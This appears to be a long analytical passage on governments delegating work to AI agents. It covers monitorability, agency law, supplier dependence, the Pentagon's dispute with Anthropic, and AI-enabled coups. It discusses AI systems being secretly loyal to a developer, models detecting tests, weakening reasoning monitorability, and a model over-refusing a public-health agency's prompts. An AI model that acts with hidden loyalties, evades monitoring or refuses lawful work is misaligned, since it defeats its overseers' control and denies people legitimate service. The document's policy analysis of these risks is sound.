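This kind of monitoring may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and recent incidents show that agents sometimes do not. A government that plans to oversee agents by reading their reasoning should therefore check that each new model's reasoning is still readable.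 Older safeguards, such as limits on which registers an agent can change and how much money it can pay out, do not depend on understanding the model.

### Reward, punishment and dismissal

A government department can use rewards and penalties, such as bonuses and fines, to influence people but not AI agents. Developers do use a kind of reward in training to make some behaviour more likely, but a department that buys a finished model normally has no part in this.

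In Huber and McCarty's model, a law cannot change what a delegate does if the expected punishment is zero, however competent the delegate is. That would be alarming with human officials, because they have preferences of their own. An AI agent may do what the law requires without any threat. But if its training or instructions lead it to do something else, punishment will not correct it, and somebody has to change the system. Control therefore depends much more on what a government does before the agent starts work.

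The legal scholar Noam Kolt reaches a similar conclusion from agency law, the body of law on people who act for others. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he identifies three familiar problems: the agent knows things that its principal does not, it has discretion over how to do the task, and it may not be loyal. The usual remedies are to design incentives, monitor the agent and enforce its duties. Kolt argues that these remedies may not work well on systems that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

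Kolt therefore proposes three principles for AI agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means an agent should take account of people other than its user. Visibility means others can tell where agents are operating and what they do. Liability means the law assigns responsibility for the harm agents cause. Inclusivity is especially important in government. An agent that decides benefit claims works for the department, but its decisions most affect the claimant, who did not choose it and cannot go to a competitor.

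Liability requires a person or organisation that can pay, lose a job or lose an election. El País reports that Albania's government never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. British law on carer's allowance is clearer because it makes an officer responsible for the computer's operation. But an officer who cannot inspect or alter the model may be responsible for errors they could not have prevented. A sensible rule would put most of the penalty on whoever could have prevented the error most easily, which might be the supplier, the team that wrote the instructions or the minister who set the deadline. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that FedAI already has 17 technology partners, so identifying who that is could be complicated.

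A department can switch off an AI agent in a minute because the agent has no employment contract, but the threat of dismissal is credible only if the department keeps a previous version, a second system or enough trained staff to take over. A manager with a thousand caseworkers can dismiss the worst ten and keep the service running. If the department instead runs a thousand copies of one agent, they all have the same fault, and switching them off stops every payment.

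### How people react to losing control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr group the problems of delegating to AI into three tensions: whether anyone can understand how the system reached a decision (assessability), whether the government can take the task back (dependency), and whether people can challenge the result (contestability). They worry about "failure by success", where early efficiency gains encourage governments to use more AI and the loss of control becomes apparent only later.

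A survey experiment in the United Kingdom tested how the public might react. Each of the 1,198 participants read three short descriptions, one about tax, one about welfare and one about bail. Human officials did the work in some descriptions, and AI did it in others. The AI descriptions explained the benefits of using AI, and some also included a paragraph about one of the three tensions. Participants then rated how much they trusted government and how strongly they felt that people were losing control over its decisions.

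| Description | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | about 4.50 |
| AI, with a warning that decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI, with a warning that decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI, with a warning that the government has become dependent | 5.43 |

The description of benefits raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71 but also made people feel less in control. Adding any of the three warnings to this description lowered trust below its level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of participants who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

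The result without a warning is the most interesting because it suggests that people can trust a government more while feeling less in control of it. A government that surveys only satisfaction would miss this. However, the effect is fairly small, and feeling in control is different from having control. People might feel in control of a human bureaucracy that ignores their complaints, or feel powerless over an AI agent even if they could successfully appeal all its decisions.

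The larger effects are harder to interpret because Wuttke and colleagues warned participants about AI but not about human officials. Some of the reaction may therefore be to bad news about government in general. Human officials can also be hard to understand, difficult to replace and almost impossible to challenge, as Robodebt's victims discovered when the department would not abandon averaging. A further experiment could give participants the same three warnings about human officials and measure how much of the difference remains.

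## Dependence on suppliers and lost skills

Few governments train the models behind their AI agents, and contractors had already helped develop most of the deployed US federal systems that Brookings could check. Governments are delegating to these firms as well as to their own staff, and may find the firms harder to direct. A minister can move an official to another post, but may be unable to replace a company if no other can keep the pension system running.

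### The competence-control dilemma

*Competence versus Control* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2020) argues that the more capable a delegate is, the harder it is to control. Governments work through other organisations to get something they lack, such as expertise, credibility or the capacity to run an operation. But a delegate that provides something valuable can also threaten to withhold it, so a government that puts competence first risks losing control of the policy. Putting control first risks a policy that fails, because tight control limits what the delegate can do. For example, a ministry that insists on approving every change to its software will wait longer for repairs.

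The paper treats this as a problem of power as well as information. A minister who knew everything a supplier was doing might still be unable to stop the supplier if nobody else could do the job.

This need not contradict Huber and McCarty's model, which implies that competent officials are easier to command, because they use "competent" to mean making fewer mistakes, while Abbott and colleagues use it to mean being able to do things the government needs. A supplier may be competent in both senses. In Huber and McCarty's formula, halving the delegate's errors doubles how far a law can move the delegate. But if the government needs the supplier so badly that the expected punishment also halves, the two effects cancel out and the government gains no command.

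A supplier's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace, so even a good firm has little if several rivals are equally good. Four things can make a supplier of government software hard to replace or overrule: secret source code, the cost of switching, the loss of staff who could do the work by hand, and the supplier's conditions of use.

### Secret code and the Horizon scandal

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for instance, a fault caused Horizon to record four times a single £8,000 cash transfer to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The branch had received £8,000 but its accounts showed £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short.

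Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and some of its engineers could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu to retrieve the detailed transaction records and explain them. The Post Office denied for years that remote changes were possible, until subpostmasters sued and the High Court ruled in December 2019 that they were possible.

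Evidence from the public inquiry suggests that the Post Office knew about at least some of the faults in Fujitsu's system. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told the inquiry in 2024 that all parties had known about bugs from the start. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found in the first volume of its report (2025) that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors.

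Fujitsu's control of the technical records made it very hard for subpostmasters to prove their innocence, which is a failure of accountability. It also meant that Post Office staff who wanted the truth had to rely on Fujitsu's account. But a right to inspect the code would have done little to change the behaviour of managers who already had reason to doubt the figures and kept defending them.

### The cost of switching

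In 2025, more than five years after the High Court's ruling, the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract because a replacement for Horizon was not ready. Moving to a new system means transferring records, retraining staff and rebuilding links to other systems while the service keeps running.

These costs protect the existing supplier from competition. Suppose a rival would charge £10 million a year for a four-year contract, and switching would cost £12 million. The existing supplier can then charge up to £13 million a year (10 + 12/4) before the agency would save money by switching. It could instead keep its price at £10 million and take longer over repairs or resist requests for records, which an audit of prices would not detect.

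### When staff can no longer do the work

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, reportedly plans to automate a million work hours a year after deep staff cuts. That equals about 480 full-time federal jobs at 2,087 hours a year each.

The number of hours saved does not measure whether the agency could do the work again if it had to. Suppose the million hours are spread evenly over the year and the software fails for four weeks. About 77,000 hours of work pile up. If 100 people still know how to do it, they need about 19 weeks to clear the backlog, even with no other duties and no new work arriving. A sensible plan would therefore state how many trained people the agency will keep, as well as how many hours it will save.

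An agency that automates a task before it cuts staff can compare the software with experienced staff and keep some of them. If it cuts the staff first, it has nobody to compare the software with and has to use it whether or not it works well.

Skills can also fade among people who stay. The best measurements come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. It is also unclear how far the result applies to caseworkers, who rely more on written rules than on trained eyesight. But it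 suggests that an agency can lose skills even while it keeps its experienced staff, if they stop practising.

### A supplier's own conditions of use

The US Defense Department has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

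On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation in March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

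#### Each side's case

The department argues that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools, without further limits from a company's terms of service. It also feared that software might refuse to work during an operation. Emil Michael, who oversees its technology, said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical systems creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

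In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei supported using AI to defend democracies and said the military already used Claude widely. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

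The two sides disagree partly about who should set limits where the law sets none and partly about how much power Anthropic had. The district court found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model once it was in use, so it had no technical means of stopping an operation halfway through.

However, Anthropic trained the models, which affects what they refuse to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Defense Department tests each new version before using it, which should catch many such refusals, but the department would still need the supplier to correct them.

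#### Two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's free-speech claim | Upheld: the government had retaliated against a critic | Rejected |
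| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

The appeals court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to prevent uses the department considered necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

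Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

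#### How dependent was the Pentagon?

Nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier, but leaving the one it had was difficult in practice. Hegseth's six-month deadline passed in late August. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported Michael's estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. The department said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after the order.

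Accounts of the final weeks differ. Michael said work on Maven, a military data platform run by Palantir, had moved to other models months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC the department was still using Claude in the week before its announcement, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A former defence official told the BBC the delay showed how painful it can be to remove a model once it is part of other systems.

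Hegseth's two threats illustrate the competence-control dilemma. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the other threat meant treating it as a danger. The district court saw this inconsistency as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. That reasoning is strong under a law concerned with hostile acts, but in Abbott and colleagues' theory, a government can worry about a supplier precisely because the supplier is essential.

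Anthropic's conditions reduced command by limiting what elected leaders could do with its models. Some citizens may welcome that, particularly those who fear surveillance. But the conditions did not provide public accountability in the sense used here, because citizens could not see how the department used Claude or make Anthropic keep its restrictions. A ban passed by Congress would apply whichever supplier the department used.

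### Which remedies work?

**In-house teams** can help with every source of dependence, since a government needs some expertise even to judge a contractor's work. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) found that more competent US federal offices had fewer delays and smaller cost overruns on their contracts. The study used changes in competence caused by employees' deaths to separate its effect from other differences between offices. It covered purchasing in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. In March 2025, GSA closed 18F, a team of technologists that had helped agencies build and buy software.

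In-house staff can still get things wrong, as Australian officials did when they specified Robodebt's income averaging. A small team that can test software, read contracts and keep a manual process working may be more useful than a large one that builds everything itself.

Using several suppliers makes it easier for an agency to leave any one of them. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the department has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. The causes may not be independent if both firms object to the same use or run on the same cloud service. The agency also has to keep its systems working with both suppliers. Replacing one model with several inside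 Maven does not make the Pentagon less dependent on Palantir.

**Open-weight models** have published trained parameters, so a government can run them on its own computers and retrain them. The supplier cannot withdraw a copy the government already has, although the licence may limit its use. The Anthropic case suggests this advantage can be smaller than it looks, because the Pentagon's copies of Claude were already fixed and Anthropic could not switch them off. With open weights, the Pentagon could also have removed unwanted refusals without asking the developer. But it would have needed staff able to retrain and test the model, and the model's reasoning would still have been hard to understand.

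**Exit clauses** are the cheapest remedy. A new GSA contract clause for language models, in force for new solicitations since 19 October 2026, gives the government broad rights over its own data and custom developments, while contractors keep their underlying models (Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026)). This should help an agency take its records to another supplier. But the agency also needs somewhere to take them, and the Pentagon missed its deadline despite the defence secretary's order. An agency could test its exit plan, and give its staff some practice, by handling a small share of cases each year with a second system or by hand.

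### Have states not always relied on contractors?

States relied on contractors long before software existed. Before the Revolution, the French crown left the collection of many of its taxes to a private company, the General Farm, which paid for the right and kept the surplus. Modern states hire firms to build roads and warships. A state can depend on a firm without obeying it. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Anthropic even during a war.

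This is good evidence that buying AI does not automatically hand control to the seller. But the comparison with the Post Office suggests that some purchases are much riskier than others. The Pentagon is one of the most powerful customers in the world, and it was using a general-purpose model with several close competitors. The Post Office's Horizon system was built for one customer, and no other firm had a replacement ready to install. A county benefits office that buys a system written around its own rules is closer to the Post Office's position, and has far less money to switch suppliers.

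## Officials as a check on rulers

When software replaces officials, a government loses people who can refuse an order as well as people who know how to do the work. A tax inspector whose chief wants an audit of the president's opponents can say no, work slowly or tell a journalist. Most theories of delegation treat disobedience as a cost, but it protects the public when the order is unlawful. Some writers therefore fear that automation will remove a check on rulers. Their argument has three premises:

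1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or disclose an unlawful order.
3. Software can do the same work and will obey whoever controls it.

If all three are true, a ruler who replaces officials with software gains command, but accountability falls because courts, legislatures and journalists have fewer people who can tell them about abuses.

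### Nixon and the tax commissioners

In September 1972, two months before a presidential election, President Richard Nixon's counsel, John Dean, brought Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of people the White House wanted the IRS to investigate. Many of them supported Nixon's opponent, George McGovern. Walters replied that acting on the request would be "disastrous", according to TIME's *More Evidence*. He took the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Dean kept pressing, but neither man gave way. Feinsilber reported in *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* that congressional investigators spent six months on the affair and found no evidence that audits had been used to harass the 575 taxpayers on the list.

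Nixon had already dismissed Commissioner Randolph Thrower, who had clashed with the White House over politically motivated audits. According to Tax Notes, Nixon chose Walters after his attorney general promised that Walters would cooperate. Walters left in April 1973 and gave the list to congressional investigators that year. The next commissioner, Donald Alexander, publicly promised to apply the tax laws without regard to party.

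The White House was well aware of the second premise. The *I.R.S. Talking Paper*, an unsigned memo that Tax Notes attributes to Dean, complained that nearly every effort in sensitive areas met with "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure".

### How often officials comply

The IRS did not always resist. From 1969 it ran a secret group that collected files on about 3,000 organisations and 8,000 people, including draft-card burners and rock-concert fans. It picked many of them for their politics rather than any sign of unpaid tax. The IRS disbanded the group three days after the press revealed what it was doing, according to TIME's *Stealth and Taxes*.

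Dean also told Nixon that a man inside the IRS used to pass him information outside official channels, until the man was promoted to another post. Feinsilber notes that even Walters did not report the White House's pressure to the Justice Department. More recently, some Australian officials went along with Robodebt although they knew of doubts about its legality.

A few refusals are more likely to stop an order when more people have to cooperate. Suppose ten officials would each independently refuse an unlawful order 20% of the time. If all ten have to take part, the order succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8^10). If any one of them can carry it out alone, it almost always succeeds. Even if each refused 80% of the time, the ruler would find a willing one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). This may be why Nixon's aides could get information from a single helpful insider but could not get audits of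 hundreds of people.

Disclosure works differently, because one person is enough to expose an abuse. If each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of 100 people will do so is 87%. With five people, it is only 10%. These figures are too high if officials take their lead from one another or if the ruler picks them for their loyalty. Still, they show how automation could help keep an abuse secret even if it replaced only the clerks and left a few senior officials in place. The software would keep a record, but that helps only if somebody outside the ruler's control can read it.

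### AI workforces and coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Mature democracies rarely face military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems could replace all these people, a small group or even one person might be able to seize a state without persuading anybody. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen in a democracy or in an autocracy such as China.

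They describe three dangers. AI systems might openly put a leader's orders above the law. They might be secretly loyal to someone, most likely an executive of the company that developed them. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Only the first necessarily gives a head of government more control. Under the second, elected leaders would lose control, because the software they relied on would serve someone else.

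Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to make government AI systems follow the law, especially in the armed forces, and do not expect AI systems to be loyal to one leader by default. But a head of state has legitimate authority over the administration and can use that authority to demand obedient systems. It is also hard to specify in advance what a system should do if, for example, the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. In a war or another emergency, governments may deploy systems before anyone has settled such questions.

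Forethought's April 2025 argument about coups assumes AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and wide use of it in the armed forces or government. A ruler could misuse a tax office with much less capable AI, used much less widely. Software can already choose whom to audit, so the third premise will probably become true of desk work long before it is true of soldiers. For some time, a ruler would still need the people who run and repair the software. They are also a check, but there are fewer of them, and a small group is easier to select for loyalty.

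Under several of Forethought's remedies, a ruler would still need the cooperation of independent people. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but think some would be harder to remove than others.

### The narrow corridor

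A government could avoid these dangers by keeping people in every post, but that has risks of its own. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are each strong enough to keep the other in check. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks.

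They think such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" (Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state), whose powers of surveillance and enforcement overwhelm society. Its reach and command would grow while its accountability shrank. Or it could become an "absent Leviathan", which loses legitimacy and the ability to govern because private groups make better use of AI. For example, if companies used AI to hide income and the tax office did not use AI to find it, the state would lose reach, no matter how independent its inspectors were.

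For similar reasons, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, are sceptical of banning AI agents from government. Citizens would miss out on better services, and officials may need AI to supervise the AI systems that companies use. A government might also feel forced to drop a ban if rival countries adopted AI agents.

Nobody can measure how wide the corridor is or where a country stands in it, so a government cannot use it to decide how many posts to automate. The corridor does imply that whenever a government extends its power, it should also strengthen the public's means of checking that power. Bullock and colleagues suggest measures such as technology that protects privacy, new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, and institutions that keep meaningful human oversight.

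### Unlawful orders and unwelcome ones

Nixon had won one election and was about to win another by a landslide. The *I.R.S. Talking Paper* described the IRS as a bureaucracy that Democrats controlled and that ignored the White House. Officials with their own politics can frustrate the voters' choice, and Weber had warned that experts can use their knowledge against their political masters. If officials could block any policy they disliked, an elected government would lose command of them, and voters would lose influence as a result. From this point of view, software that faithfully carries out a minister's instructions makes government more democratic.

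The usual reply is that officials should carry out lawful policies they dislike, or resign, but should refuse unlawful orders. The White House's demands included both kinds. The *I.R.S. Talking Paper* called for more Nixon supporters in the agency, which a president may seek within the rules on appointments. It also called for access to the agency's information about "our political enemies". Winning an election does not entitle a president to that information, because the office has legal limits.

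Some demands are harder to classify. The author also complained that the IRS had not cracked down on tax-exempt foundations that funded left-wing causes. It would be lawful to enforce the conditions for tax exemption against every foundation, even if many officials disliked the policy, but an abuse to enforce them only against the president's critics. An inspector who sees only one foundation's file cannot tell which is happening. Nixon's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, wanted to exploit this difficulty by pulling many Republicans' tax files along with the Democrats' and then not looking at the Republican ones.

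How officials resist also matters. Walters refused openly and told his superior why, so Nixon could use his authority to replace him. An official who quietly delays gives the government and the public no stated objection to answer or judge. Delay may sometimes be the only safe way to obstruct a dangerous order, but it is the hardest of the three reactions to defend because it works equally well against a lawful policy.

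### What DOGE automated

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) seems a natural test of the third premise, because it combined deep staff cuts with ambitious plans for AI. President Trump created it in January 2025 and set it to end in July 2026, and Elon Musk led it unofficially for the first few months. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an American official watching DOGE closely, who described its goal as "replacing the human workforce with machines".

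Two critical essays from 2025 help separate what DOGE did from what it promised. Salvaggio wrote *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) less than three weeks after DOGE began. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders looked back on DOGE in September in *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security.

| Area | What DOGE did | What was planned or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Cut agencies' staff and effectively disbanded USAID, the foreign aid agency | AI would take over much of the work |
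| Data | Took control of computer systems at several agencies and began mining veterans' benefit records | A central store of government data |
| Regulation | Introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" | Removing about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules |

Schneier and Sanders found few savings and few successful examples of automation. Both essays oppose DOGE, so they may overlook work that went well, and neither covers DOGE's last ten months. But the General Services Administration also cut its staff first and planned to automate the work afterwards.

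We can therefore learn little from DOGE about whether obedient software can replace disobedient officials, because it mostly removed the officials without replacing them. Salvaggio argues that removing them without replacement was the point. He thinks AI can serve this purpose even if it governs badly, as long as people believe it could compete with officials for long enough to get the officials out. If he is right, a ruler can gain command even when the third premise is false.

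In September 1972, Nixon said he wanted to dismiss everyone at the IRS whom earlier administrations had hired. Haldeman explained that the White House had usually avoided mass dismissals because it had nobody to fill the jobs, then suggested leaving them empty. Promising that software will do the work makes it easier to defend leaving jobs empty, whether or not the software exists.

Removing officials who can check a ruler also weakens the administration the ruler commands. Schneier and Sanders warn that DOGE's cuts could double the number of Americans who die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, from about 30,000. If that forecast proved right, the president would have gained control over the Social Security Administration while making it less able to process claims.

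Accountability also suffered, but mostly for reasons unrelated to software. According to Schneier and Sanders, the administration dismissed independent inspectors general and avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements, and for months it was unclear who was in charge of DOGE. An elected president may legitimately want a smaller bureaucracy. The more serious charge is that DOGE bypassed Congress, which decides how the government spends its money.

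The deregulation tool comes closest to what the third premise describes. If an official needed an hour to read each rule, 200,000 rules would take about 96 officials a year, and some of them might object. Software could list rules to repeal without those officials. But a repeal normally has to go through public notice and comment, and a court can set it aside if it is arbitrary. The tool could therefore select rules much faster than the government could legally repeal them.

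Schneier and Sanders do not blame the technology. They argue that a different administration could have used AI to translate public services into more languages or to speed up decisions on disability claims.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want to build the check into the software. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their superiors into trouble.

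The proposal, like Kolt's principles for AI agents, borrows from agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes human agents have their own duty to obey the law, so their principals cannot profit by delegating illegal work to them. Unlike an AI agent, a human official who breaks the law may also face prosecution or a lawsuit.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop the man's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Even in a US state whose law protects the state from such lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has no remedy. He cannot sue the agent, because it is not a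 legal person, or the medical staff, because the agent deceived them, and the state is still protected.

This gap exists partly because no human gave the order. A law that made a named officer responsible for the agent, as British benefits law does for computer decisions, might narrow it. But compensation would come only after the damage, which O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent.

Earlier scholars mostly assumed that somebody would have to translate the law into code, the step that went wrong in Colorado's benefits system. Language models can read statutes and court rulings directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic already include obedience to the law in their instructions for their models. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) emphasizes checking, before an agent receives government power, that it will obey the law even if instructed not to. That check will be difficult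 if models can often tell when they are being tested. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that courts could cancel government directives from agents without this safeguard.

An agent that refuses too readily would revive the democratic objection. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 orders are unlawful, and that an agent refuses 95% of those and 2% of the lawful ones. It would refuse 95 unlawful orders and 1,998 lawful ones, so about 95% of its refusals would be mistakes. The same problem will arise whenever unlawful orders are rare. An agent could instead refuse only clear violations and pass doubtful orders to a person, who would have to decide in writing. That person would need to be independent of whoever gave the order, so that rulers do not judge their own instructions.

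Even an AI agent that understood the law perfectly could help with an abuse if it saw only part of the plan. Haldeman's plan would have begun with a seemingly even-handed request for files on both Democrats and Republicans. The abuse would have come later, when a person read only the Democrats' files. Human clerks could miss this too, but they might hear about it later from a colleague.

### Who would define the law?

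Officials, courts and politicians often disagree about what the law requires. A government that wanted its AI agents to follow the law would have to decide whose interpretation they should use. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several answers, as does Forethought, but each answer has a serious drawback.

| Whose reading the agent follows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Its own | It might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it in every office at once |
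| The president's legal advisers | The ruler would in effect decide what the ruler may do |
| Its prediction of what a court would say | Many rules that bind the executive never come before a court |
| A special committee's | Members could take power if every system deferred to them |
| What the authors of the rules intended | Authors might have intentions that nobody else can see in the text |

The second answer causes a particular problem in the United States, where the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive to use agents that sometimes reject those interpretations. If Congress could not, law-following agents would offer little protection against a president with compliant lawyers.

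Predicting the courts is the most attractive of the five approaches because it ties the agent to an existing human authority. But an agent should not conclude that an act is legal just because somebody could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. And if one judge's ruling in a dispute changed the behaviour of every government agent overnight, that judge would have enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

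*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) adds further choices, such as which country's law applies, which areas of law the agent should follow, and whether it should stick to a law's wording or consider its purpose. Scholars have not settled these questions. More than forty of them met to discuss law-following AI in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas without trying to present a consensus.

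A ruler might also get the law changed. Kolt and colleagues describe obedience to the law as a minimum, which AI systems need other safeguards to supplement. If a legislature made it legal to audit the president's critics, a law-following agent would carry out the audits, while some human officials would refuse on grounds of conscience. Designers could give agents ethical limits beyond the law, but somebody would have to choose them. If the supplier did, the government would face the same dispute that the Pentagon had with Anthropic. Peterson warns that the next government also inherits any system for reviewing AI decisions.

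Refusing an order also does less for accountability than disclosing it. Walters stopped the audits in 1972, but Congress could investigate properly only once it had the list. An AI agent that refused an order and told nobody would leave the ruler free to try another system or another official. A legislature could require every refusal to be reported automatically, along with the order, to an inspector outside the executive. It would have to pass that law before a ruler began giving unlawful orders, because such a ruler would have strong reason to veto it.

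## Automation and the information problem of autocracies

The officials who can refuse or expose a ruler's orders also tell the ruler what is happening. In an autocracy, they often have good reason to lie. A county head who reports a failed harvest may lose their job, and a citizen who complains about it online may go to prison.

China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases after the 2003 SARS epidemic. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities punished the doctor who first reported it and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over, according to Farrell, Newman and Wallace's *Spirals of Delusion* (2022).

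Suppose 20 of a ruler's 100 counties have a food shortage, and the head of a county with a shortage admits it only 10% of the time. The ruler hears about two shortages. The other 98 counties all report that nothing is wrong, but 18 of them, or about 18%, are short of food. Without any reports, the ruler would have put each county's chance of a shortage at 20%, so a reassuring report adds almost no information.

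Rulers have a similar problem with citizens. They want to stop unhappy people from organising, but also to know how unhappy the public is (Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). Censorship makes organising harder but also hides discontent from rulers, so some regimes run opinion polls whose results only officials may read.

### Can sensors replace honest reports?

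Satellite images can reveal shortages that officials might hide to protect their careers. If the images revealed 18 of the 20 shortages and raised no false alarms, only two of the remaining 82 counties, about 2%, would have a hidden shortage. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued along these lines that concentrating all information in one place, a handicap for dictatorships in the twentieth century, might become their great advantage in the twenty-first. Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, adds that AI helps autocrats with the loyalty of their own agents.

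Farrell and colleagues reply that software often learns from data that people have already distorted out of fear. If the ruler trained a model on the county heads' reports instead of satellite images, the model would underestimate how common shortages are.

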